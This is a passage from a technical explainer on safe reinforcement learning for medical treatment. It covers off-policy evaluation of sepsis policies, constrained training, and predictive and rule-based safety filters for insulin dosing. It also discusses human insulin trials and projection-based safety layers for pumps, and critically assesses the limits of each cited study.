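These values come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from records of patients treated under another. The version that Komorowski and colleagues used, weighted importance sampling, gives each recorded patient i a weight:

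wᵢ = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_clin(a | s)

Here π is the new policy, π_clin is an estimate of how often clinicians chose each action, and a and s are the recorded action and state at each step. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the recorded returns:

V(π) = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Gᵢ is patient i's return. A patient counts for more if the new policy would have been likely to give the treatment that the patient actually received.

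With a deterministic policy, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the clinician departs from the policy. If clinicians agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 262,000 would match it through all 18 steps of a 72-hour record, so the estimate would depend on very few people. The weights also correct only for reasons for treatment decisions that appear in the records. If doctors withheld a drug because a patient looked well but did not record that impression, the estimate would attribute the patient's recovery to the policy.

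Dividing the records into fixed time steps adds another error. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin policies on data from a diabetes simulator, then ran them in the same simulator to compare predicted with actual performance. With data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps, the usual evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that produced the data.

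Averaging within a time step can also hide rule violations. A patient with a MAP of 45 for one hour and 65 for the next three averages 60, so a check on the four-hour average would miss scenario A.

Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Only three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on old records.

### Training with a limit on expected cost

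When retraining the AI Clinician, the researchers set the penalty for a hazardous decision and accepted however many such decisions remained. In constrained training, the designers instead set how much hazard to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to stay within that limit.

The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r, and a cost c with a limit d. The cost might be 1 for each hazardous decision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that solves

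maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward over a patient's stay, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. Both usually count later steps slightly less. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two totals into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

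λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The step size η sets how quickly λ changes. λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty on hazardous actions, and falls when the policy is under the limit, though never below zero. The penalty in the retrained AI Clinician corresponds to a λ fixed at 30, with no limit d.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each could receive one hazardous dose. The model predicts no benefit for 900 of them and a gain of 40 points for the other 100. The designers set the limit at d = 0.05, which allows 50 hazardous doses per 1,000 patients.

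The policy gives the hazardous dose to all 100 patients when λ is below 40, for an expected cost of 0.1, and to none of them when λ is above 40. With η = 80 and a starting value of 30, λ rises to 34, 38 and 42, then alternates between 38 and 42. The number of hazardous doses therefore alternates between 100 and 0, averaging the permitted 50. The best policy within the limit gives the dose to half of the 100 patients, chosen at random.

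That policy satisfies the constraint exactly, and 50 patients in every 1,000 still receive a hazardous dose. Training also assigns the permitted hazardous doses to the cases where the expected gain is largest. If that gain appears only because doctors gave the dose mainly to patients who were going to recover anyway, the hazardous doses go to the cases where the model most overestimates the benefit.

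Setting d to zero would close this gap in theory, because cost is never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means no violations. However, the algorithm has to estimate the cost from records or a simulator, and a policy with no violations there may still have some in real patients, especially if they differ from the patients in the data.

A policy that does well on average can also do badly for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The system's recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. When the researchers gave 228 physicians six complex decisions, those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following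 the system would have meant choosing it 31.8% of the time. Letting doctors overrule the policy is therefore a useful safeguard, though these doctors still missed the best treatment more than 40% of the time.

### Learning the limits from clinicians' records

Constrained training needs a cost function, which is hard to specify for sepsis. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tried to infer one from what clinicians avoid. They first trained a model to imitate treatments and predict patients' responses. They then conditioned it on unrealistically high rewards, which pushed it to generate treatment sequences likely to break clinicians' unwritten rules. A second network, the Constraint Transformer, used each patient's whole history as well as the current state, and learned to assign low cost to the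 recorded treatments and high cost to the generated ones. Finally, the researchers trained a policy with a limit on its expected cost.

The safety limits were meant to prevent very high vasopressor doses and sudden dose changes. An earlier policy without constraints recommended more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.44% of cases, compared with 2.27% for physicians, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 in 21% of cases. With the learned cost, both policy rates fell to zero.

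The highest dose the new policy recommended was 0.11, which barely reaches the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fang and colleagues give. For a patient in severe shock, that looks like undertreatment. They argue that the policy isn't overly conservative, and it is certainly less conservative than their earlier policy, which was trained with a hand-written cost and never gave vasopressors. Zero violations in this test also don't guarantee future compliance, because the constraint still applies to an average.

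The evidence on survival is indirect because all the patients were treated by clinicians, not by the policy. The researchers took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died, ranked them by how closely their real doses matched the new policy's, and counted the survivors in the closer half. Survivors made up 65.2% of that half for vasopressors and 57.2% for fluids, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But a policy that recommends almost no vasopressor will match patients who needed almost none, and those patients tend to survive whatever the policy's merits. The same caution applies to Komorowski and colleagues' finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's.

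Off-policy evaluation was also inconclusive. Fang and colleagues compared their policy with nine others, including random doses and no drugs. Theirs ranked first by weighted importance sampling but last by the doubly robust method, another standard estimator.

### Limits on the patient's condition

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts limits on outcomes instead of doses. Its method, OGSRL, is designed to keep blood oxygen saturation at 92% or more and urine output at 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour or more, by capping the expected penalty for falling short. A "guardian" also limits how often the policy enters combinations of patient condition and treatment that are rare in the records, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

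The guardian has a mathematical guarantee that, given enough data and certain assumptions, the policy will stay close to past treatment for a set number of steps with a stated probability. This doesn't guarantee safety, because past treatment can include much that a safety reviewer would call hazardous, as scenario A suggests.

The researchers trained and tested the policy in a simulator that predicts a patient's next condition from the most similar recorded cases. Compared with standard care, the full method reduced the share of low-oxygen states by 49.8% and of low-urine states by 19.6%. About half of the low-oxygen states and four fifths of the low-urine states remained, even though training explicitly limited both. Without the guardian, the same algorithm's doses almost never matched the clinicians', and the simulation could not produce a usable mortality estimate.

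Yan and colleagues report that estimated mortality fell from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38% under their policy, a reduction of 78%. The 1.38% is the share of simulated patients who reached a state labelled as death before the simulation ended. In the 2018 selection from the same database, 11.3% of intensive care patients died in hospital, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the patient groups and time spans differ. No real patient has been treated under the policy. It was also trained in the same kind of simulator used to evaluate it, so it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

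Yan and colleagues prefer to set limits during training, partly because they consider real-time correction infeasible in medical treatment. This view is reasonable for outcomes such as urine output, which responds slowly to treatment, but too pessimistic for doses, since hospitals already check orders and pump rates in real time.

### Safety between decisions

A patient can also deteriorate between two decisions. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, designed a policy that chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check. They also replaced the limit on average cost with a stricter one:

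Probability(the patient stays in the safe region at every moment) ≥ 1 − α

This limit does not allow good results in one patient to offset a long violation in another, but it still permits a share α of patients to leave the safe region.

The method enforces the limit by applying a safety margin at each check. If lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by 1.5 before the next check, the policy must keep it below 7.0 at the current one. A longer wait requires a wider margin, which favours earlier checks for unstable patients. The method divides the permitted risk α among the checks. With eight checks and α = 5%, each interval gets about 0.6%, half for the chance that the patient fails the check and half for the chance that the patient's condition changes by more than the margin allows.

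In the main test, the policy with flexible timing kept lactate within the limit after hour 20 in all 500 simulated runs. The same training algorithm with evenly spaced checks did so in 0.6% of runs. Flexible timing alone was not enough. Two unconstrained algorithms that also chose their own timing stayed safe in only 25.8% and 3.2% of runs.

The simulator for this test imitated a single patient, so the 100% result applies only to that patient. The researchers also used a constant margin instead of the varying margin in their proof, so the proof doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

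The limit of 8.5 is also very permissive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors regard lactate above 2 as abnormal, and that mortality rises significantly when lactate exceeds 4. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a set of standard tests for such policies, sets its violation threshold at 4.0. In the runs with a perfect safety score, lactate averaged 6.2.

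## Insulin advice for patients the model has never seen

The lactate policy's perfect score came from a simulator of one patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that kind of result carries over to other people. They trained insulin policies with eight constrained-training algorithms, each on a single simulated patient, then ran them on patients whose bodies responded differently. (Lamp works for Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors.)

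The simulator is a set of equations that describe how food, insulin and exercise change blood glucose. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes with or without one. Every five minutes the policy receives the glucose reading, an estimate of the insulin still active, and the time and size of the next planned meal. It can then recommend a bolus (a single dose of fast-acting insulin), some carbohydrate, both or neither. In patients with pumps, a steady background supply of insulin runs separately.

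### One training patient, nine new ones

For each type of diabetes, the researchers trained one policy on a child, one on an adolescent and one on an adult. The constraint limited the expected total penalty over a simulated day, and the penalty rose as glucose moved outside 70 to 180 mg/dL. Several of the algorithms enforced the limit with a Lagrangian multiplier, as in the sepsis example. The researchers then used each policy, without retraining, to advise nine new patients for a simulated week. These patients differed in traits the policy could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

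The table gives time in range, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180. The table uses the algorithms' usual abbreviations.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
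| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Ten percentage points is nearly two and a half hours a day. The researchers also calculated a risk index, which weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose, and treated a score below 5 as safe. The first seven algorithms all met that target on their training patients but missed it on the new ones. PCPO had never learned to control glucose, so its performance had little room to drop.

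Some drop is unsurprising, since a limit on expected cost applies only to the training conditions. The size of the drop is less informative because Kwon and colleagues used one training patient per group to imitate a shortage of data. That is a severe test, and they did not check how much of the gap would close with ten or a hundred patients per group.

### Why the danger arrives late

A bolus works slowly because the insulin has to pass from under the skin into the blood. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that the glucose sensor adds its own lag. A policy that reacts only to the current reading can therefore give a second dose before the first has finished working, which clinicians call insulin stacking.

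Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours, and that the target is 120. At noon the reading is 200, so the policy gives 2 units. At one o'clock the reading is 180, which is 60 too high, so it gives 1.5 more. But three quarters of the first dose has yet to act, and that alone would have brought glucose down to 120. With both doses, glucose falls to 75 by four o'clock and 60 by five.

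A rule that forbids insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL permits both of these doses, because the readings were 200 and 180 at the time. By the time glucose falls below 70 and the rule applies, the insulin is already in the body.

The policies in the table were in fact operating under rules of this kind. The simulator rejected any bolus when the reading was below 70, required at least an hour between boluses and allowed no more than eight a day. The second dose in the example would have passed all three checks. Among the new patients with type 1 diabetes, the rate of low-glucose events was still between 7.6% and 13.4%, depending on the algorithm. (These rates are not shares of time, since they don't add up to 100% with the time in range and the rate of high-glucose events.)

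### Forecasting each dose before giving it

To catch delayed effects, Kwon and colleagues added a predictive filter that runs between the trained policy and the patient at each five-minute step.

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter strongly favours a rescue snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and discourages all insulin. It needs no forecast for this.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the filter makes no forecast and largely leaves the decision to the policy.
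3. If glucose is 80 or more, the filter takes the few boluses that the policy considers most probable and pairs each with every available meal size, including none.
4. For each pair, a model forecasts the patient's glucose. The filter marks the pair as unsafe if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.
5. The filter lowers the probability of the unsafe pairs, and the policy chooses from the adjusted probabilities. If no pair is unsafe, this step changes nothing.

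A separate fixed rule discourages larger boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180. The filter also uses fixed rules when it has too little history to make a forecast.

The forecasting model adapts to each patient without retraining. It contains several neural networks that each predict a possible course for the next readings. For a new patient, the program finds the weighted mix of these predictions that best fits recent stretches of the patient's data, then uses the same weights to forecast the next readings. This adaptation reduced the average forecast error by only 1% to 10%, compared with using one set of weights for everyone with the same type of diabetes.

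The filter stops forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80, which is odd because that range includes the start of hypoglycaemia, the condition the filter is meant to prevent. Kwon and colleagues explain that small amounts of noise near the boundary made the filter overreact and recommend repeated snacks. Switching off forecasting in this range stopped the overreaction, but it leaves the policy to manage a patient who is at 75 and falling fast. The simulator's own rule still blocks insulin below 70, but the filter doesn't prompt the patient to eat until glucose reaches 60.

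### The margin and the theorem

The clinical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, and the filter uses 80 to allow for forecast errors. Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for this margin. Let ε be the size of the margin, here 10 mg/dL, and let H be the length of the forecast. The assumption is that, for any action,

Probability(the forecast is never more than ε too high during H) ≥ 1 − α

If that holds, then any action whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε satisfies

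Probability(true glucose stays at or above 70 during H) ≥ 1 − α

The proof takes one line. If the glucose forecast never drops below 80 and is never more than 10 too high, true glucose never drops below 70. A matching result covers high glucose.

The filter's safety therefore depends on the forecast errors. The researchers set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. These figures don't give a value for α, because they are averages rather than probabilities and only errors in one direction matter for low glucose. But a forecast with an average error of 30 mg/dL is very unlikely to be within 10 mg/dL of the true value nearly all the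 time. The filter was supposed to compensate for the policy's poor performance on new patients, but its own model also performs poorly on them.

The assumption must also hold for each patient and each dose separately. Suppose the forecast is more than 10 too high in 5% of cases on average, and the policy proposes 1,000 doses that would all cause low glucose. The filter catches at least 950 of them and passes at most 50, but every dose it passes is harmful. An average reliability of 95% across many patients would therefore be weak evidence that the doses that get through are safe.

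The guarantee also covers only the forecast period. Kwon and colleagues tested the model up to two hours ahead. In the stacking example, a perfect two-hour forecast made at one o'clock would end at three, when glucose is still 110, so the filter would pass the second dose. Real fast-acting insulin has more of its effect in the first two hours than the example assumes, so a real forecast would catch more of the fall. Later checks can't remove the insulin, but they can trigger a recommendation to eat once the fall appears in the forecast.

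### A penalty in place of a ban

Even when the forecast is right, the filter doesn't strictly forbid an unsafe action. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The researchers chose the size of the penalty for each algorithm by testing it on validation data. If the policy gives unsafe actions a total probability p, the filter changes this to

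p·e^−β / (p·e^−β + 1 − p)

where β is the penalty. For p = 0.9, a penalty of 5 leaves a 5.7% chance of an unsafe action, and a penalty of 15 leaves about three chances in a million. The larger penalty is close to a ban in this case. But if the policy is almost certain of its mistake, with p = 0.999, a penalty of 5 still leaves an 87% chance. By the terminology used for the other methods, this is a soft constraint applied at run time.

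The second gap is that the filter forecasts only the boluses that the policy rates most highly, and the theorem covers only these. If all of them are unsafe, the penalties shift probability towards unchecked boluses. Suppose the checked actions have 97% of the probability and the unchecked ones 3%. After a penalty of 5 on every checked action, the unchecked ones have 82%. As the rule is written, this can happen whenever glucose is well above 180, because no dose lowers it at once and every forecast breaks the upper limit. Replacing the penalties with a true mask would close the first gap, but closing the second would need a fallback action for when no checked action passes.

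### What the predictive filter changed

Despite these weaknesses, the filter usually helped. The table shows its effect on the new patients. Variability here is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

| Patients | Change in time in range, in points | Average over the eight algorithms | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | −0.2 to +8.1 | +4.5 | None |
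| Type 2, pump | +2.0 to +14.2 | +7.8 | 2, both slightly |
| Type 2, no pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | +4.4 | 3, by 4 to 5 points |

The paper's headline gains of 13 to 14 points come from two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In a separate test across all three types, CPO gained only 3.5 points. That test also varied how often patients followed the advice, and when they followed only half of it, every algorithm still gained 1.9 to 5.0 points from the filter.

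Kwon and colleagues attribute the extra variability to rescue snacks, which raise glucose sharply, and regard it as a sign that the rescues worked. The rate of low-glucose events did fall for all three affected algorithms in patients without a pump. With TRPO-Lag, for instance, it fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, but the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%, so the patients were also overshooting. This is probably a good trade because low glucose is the more immediate danger, though 14.0% is still not a safe rate.

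The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For CPO without a pump, the filtered rate of low-glucose events averaged 9.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 16.6. A hospital would install only one trained policy, and it could learn little from the average about how that policy would perform.

For the seven competent algorithms, the filter intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions. The results don't show how many of these interventions were unnecessary. The forecasts are slow to compute, but this matters much less than it would for a robot because decisions are five minutes apart.

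### The fixed-rule filter

The researchers compared their filter with a simpler one, modelled on safety features in commercial insulin pumps. Below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue snack and bans insulin. When glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses. Above 250, it forces a correction bolus, provided that less than 2 units of insulin are still active from earlier doses. For patients with type 1 diabetes, two of the algorithms gave these results:

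| Algorithm and filter | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no filter | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no filter | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules can set off a cycle. A forced correction lowers glucose too far, the low triggers a forced snack, and the snack raises glucose towards another correction. Each rule is sensible alone, but none is adjusted for the recent effects of the others. The thresholds are also the same for everyone, although the simulated patients weighed between 24 and 111 kg, and 2 units of active insulin affect the lightest and heaviest patients quite differently.

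Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictive filter is better, and it usually did better on time in range and overall risk. However, the fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events with all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. If the hard limit is meant to prevent dangerous lows, and a somewhat higher average glucose is acceptable, the fixed rules worked better. A designer could also keep the rules that block insulin and drop the one that forces it, though the researchers did not test this combination.

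They also report that fixed rules can do better when the underlying policy is bad, and give PCPO and CUP as examples. They reason, soundly, that the predictive filter only reweights what the policy proposes, so it can do little if the policy gives good actions almost no probability, whereas fixed rules can impose an action regardless. But their detailed results show only a small advantage. With PCPO, which neither filter made fit to use, the fixed rules gave a higher time in range for patients without a pump, 47.3% against 45.4%, and a slightly lower one for the other two types. With CUP, the fixed rules gave a lower time in range for all three types.

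Other groups have built similar safeguards and tested them in simulators. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, adjust the policy's dose according to current glucose and its trend, an approach that falls between a fixed rule and a forecast. Their controller kept the median simulated patient in range 87.45% of the time, with no severe lows. Huang and colleagues object that a correction based on current readings can't act before a problem starts. Their own system forecasts the effects of candidate doses, rules out any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL, and switches to a separate safety controller if no candidate passes. Kwon and colleagues' filter lacks such a fallback. But 54 is the threshold for serious low glucose, so the check has no margin for a forecast that is too high. With Huang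 and colleagues' system, time in range for simulated adults rose by about 2.5 percentage points, to 72.5%, without an increase in severe events.

### Trials in people

The best-known human test of reinforcement learning for insulin took place at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, then used it to adjust the insulin of 16 patients for up to five days. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dL in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL went from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

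The trial had no control group. The patients received standard hospital meals and daily dose adjustments, so their glucose would probably have improved under a doctor's care too.

The main safeguard was a physician, who confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Physicians accepted 90.2% of the recommendations and rejected the rest, so the results reflect both the policy's recommendations and the physicians' decisions.

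The researchers also built some caution into training by combining the reward with a penalty for departing from the doses clinicians had given. This penalty keeps the policy near familiar practice but doesn't set a firm limit. The policy could choose any dose from 1 to 40 units. The 40-unit maximum is a very loose hard cap, since patients in a later trial of the same group's system received a median of 27 units in a whole day.

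Wang and colleagues' system also included a glucose forecasting model, whose errors show how hard it is to predict glucose in real patients. Its average error for forecasts up to a day ahead was 38 mg/dL on one set of patients and 41 mg/dL on another. These forecasts extend much further than two hours, so they would be expected to be less accurate than those in the simulator. But a filter that relied on them would need a margin far wider than 10 mg/dL and would block many ordinary doses.

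The later trial did include a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by the system or by senior physicians. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The system met the criterion set before the trial for being "not inferior", which was that the interval stay above −6. Patients in both groups spent about 3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and no one had a severe low.

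Physicians again reviewed the system's recommendations every morning, this time accepting 752 of 760 (98.9%). The recommendations may have been good, as the glucose results suggest, or physicians may have become less inclined to question them. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two. Either way, the review stopped only eight doses, which is little evidence of whether it would stop a dangerous one.

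A trial of this size also cannot rule out rare harm. There were no cases of severe hypoglycaemia among 75 patients, but the true risk over a five-day stay could still be as high as about 4%. Ying and colleagues also excluded many of the patients most likely to respond differently from those in the training data, including people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, people with severe infections and people due for surgery. Someone with failing kidneys is the sort of new patient for whom the simulated policies did badly.

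Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found only seven, including this one. None reported an increase in severe low blood sugar, but most were small and short. The systems also had little in common, as some advised a patient or a doctor while others controlled a pump directly.

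Six adults with type 1 diabetes used AIDANET, one of the systems that controlled a pump, for a week at home. Nobody confirmed each dose, but the neural network avoided trial and error, the riskiest part of reinforcement learning, by learning to copy a conventional control algorithm. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and that they were identical whenever glucose was below 70. Participants spent 67.7% of the time in range without announcing meals, and 1.6% below 70. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, describes a similar pilot trial in which a neural network kept patients in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for the established algorithm, with one sixth of the computation. Engineers can check such a network dose by dose against an algorithm they already understand, which isn't possible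 for a policy that has learned its own way of dosing.

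## Insulin pumps: moving each dose to the nearest permitted one

Engineers can also leave a complicated controller unchanged and correct each dose just before the pump delivers it. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller proposes a dose every five minutes, and a final "Safety Layer" replaces any forbidden dose with the nearest permitted one. The layer logs every change, so engineers can see how heavily the controller depends on its limits.

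### How projection finds the nearest dose

Suppose the limits require a dose x to lie between l and u, and the controller proposes a. Projection chooses the x that minimises (x − a)². This squared distance grows as x moves away from a in either direction, so the answer is a itself if a is permitted, and otherwise the end of the interval closer to a:

x* = min(max(a, l), u)

Zhang and colleagues allow 0 to 3.0 units per five-minute cycle, and a change of at most 0.75 units from the last dose. The ends of the interval are therefore

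l = max(0, last dose − 0.75) and u = min(3.0, last dose + 0.75)

If the last dose was 0.5 units and the controller proposes 2.4, the permitted range is 0 to 1.25 and the patient gets 1.25.

Some actions consist of several numbers, such as the movements of a robot's joints, and one limit can involve all of them. A linear limit has the form gᵀx ≤ b, where x is the list of numbers, g is a list of weights and gᵀx is the weighted sum. The task becomes

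minimise ½‖x − a‖² subject to gᵀx ≤ b

The Lagrangian has the same structure as in constrained training, but here it applies to a single action:

L(x, λ) = ½‖x − a‖² + λ(gᵀx − b), with λ ≥ 0

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives x = a − λg. If a already satisfies the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise the solution lies exactly on the limit, so gᵀ(a − λg) = b, and therefore λ = (gᵀa − b) / gᵀg. One formula covers both cases:

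x* = a − [max(0, gᵀa − b) / gᵀg] g

Suppose a controller proposes 4 units of long-acting insulin and 3 of fast-acting, and the total must not exceed 5. The excess is 2, both weights are 1 and gᵀg is 2, so each dose falls by 1, to 3 and 2. The formula treats a unit of each insulin as equally important, but a doctor might prefer to cut only the fast-acting dose.

The one-limit formula can fail when several limits apply. For a proposal of 0.5 and 6 units, it subtracts 0.75 from each and returns a long-acting dose of −0.25. If doses also cannot be negative, the nearest permitted pair is 0 and 5. In general, finding the nearest permitted pair means solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that here minimises squared distance subject to linear limits.

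Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, attached a solver for such problems to a neural network that controlled a robot arm, with 36 limits on the joints and 20 to prevent collisions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided the solver by assuming that at most one limit affects the answer at a time, which leaves the formula above. In their version, a small neural network supplies g by predicting how an action will change a safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall. Their policy never left the safe region in four simulated tasks, with the limits placed slightly inside the region's real edge to leave some room for prediction errors and momentum.

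### The controller and its simulated patients

Zhang and colleagues' controller combines learned forecasts with a search. Five neural networks predict glucose from up to 24 hours of readings and doses. Every five minutes, a planner generates 64 possible dose sequences for the next hour, forecasts their effects, and searches again around the best tenth, for eight rounds in all. It tests each sequence under 12 random disturbances, such as sensor errors, and gives extra weight to the worst 20% of the results, the "tail risk" of the paper's title. The controller then proposes the first dose of the final sequence, and the layer moves it to the nearest permitted dose.

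The main test used ten simulated adults and adolescents, with three runs each. The last column of the table covers the worst-affected fifth of the patients, or two of the ten.

| Condition | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time below 70, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Noisy sensor | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
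| Errors in the delivered dose | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Doses one cycle late | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |

Without disturbances, the averages just met the usual clinical targets, but the two worst-affected patients had low glucose for more than two and a half hours a day. With a noisy sensor, these patients' time below range nearly tripled while average time in range didn't change, so checking only time in range would have missed the problem.

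### A layer that changed every dose

The audit mainly measures the share of doses the layer changes and the average size of the change, |a − x*|. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the layer changed 100% of doses, by an average of 1.665 units. Patients in the main test received about 46 units a day, or 0.16 per cycle, so the average correction was about ten times the average dose. The researchers suggest that the bounds were too tight, the proposals were too aggressive or poorly calibrated, or both.

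Projection moves a forbidden dose to one end of the permitted interval. If the layer changed every dose, each one must have been 0 units, 3.0 units, or exactly 0.75 units above or below the previous dose. After the first dose of zero, the only possible doses would have been 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.0 units. The controller could then have determined whether the dose went up or down, but not by how much.

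For such doses to average 0.16 units, at least 79% of them must have been zero. The layer changes a dose to zero only when the proposed dose is negative, and no pump can deliver a negative dose. If the analysed run was typical, most of the corrections raised an impossible dose to zero rather than reducing a dangerous one.

The planner's design could produce this. It projects every candidate dose before forecasting its effects, so that the forecasts match what the pump will deliver. A proposal of −2 units can therefore get the same score as a proposal of 0, and the search isn't penalised for leaving the permitted range. A high intervention rate would then be a poor measure of how dangerous the controller is without the layer. Separate counts of increases and reductions could settle the question, but the audit records only the absolute size of each change.

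Zhang and colleagues also tried bounds adapted to each patient's insulin sensitivity. With these bounds, the layer changed 72% of doses, by an average of 0.86 units, and time below range fell from 3.8% to 3.2%.

### Permitted doses and safe glucose

Zhang and colleagues say the layer guarantees that doses stay within the programmed bounds, not that glucose stays safe. Unlike the predictive filter for insulin advice, it doesn't forecast the effects of the doses it passes. With the same layer in place, patients spent 3.8% of the time below range under the planner and 34.7% under TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. (A paired comparison in the same paper puts this gap at 20 percentage points instead of 31, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) When the planner used only average results instead of its full risk score, time below range rose to 6.1%, again with the same layer.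 Patients' safety depended heavily on the controller, and the bounds did not compensate for a poor one.

The bounds are also so loose that a controller starting from zero could give 46.5 units, about a full day's insulin, in 85 minutes without breaking either limit. Some systems therefore also limit the insulin still active in the body, as Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*.

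OpenAPS is a free design that people with type 1 diabetes use to automate their own pumps. Its original version must never give insulin faster than the patient can easily counteract by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. One of its caps is three times the patient's highest scheduled background rate. For someone on a steady 1 unit an hour, this cap allows 0.25 units per five minutes, a twelfth of Zhang and colleagues' maximum. The comparison is a little unfair because this version leaves mealtime doses to the patient, whereas Zhang and colleagues' controller also has to cover meals.

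### When no dose satisfies every limit

In an invented example, a patient's last dose was 5 units and one rule limits the change to 1 unit, so the next dose must be between 4 and 6 units. The patient's glucose then drops, and another rule requires a dose of 0. No dose satisfies both rules, so projection has no permitted dose to choose.

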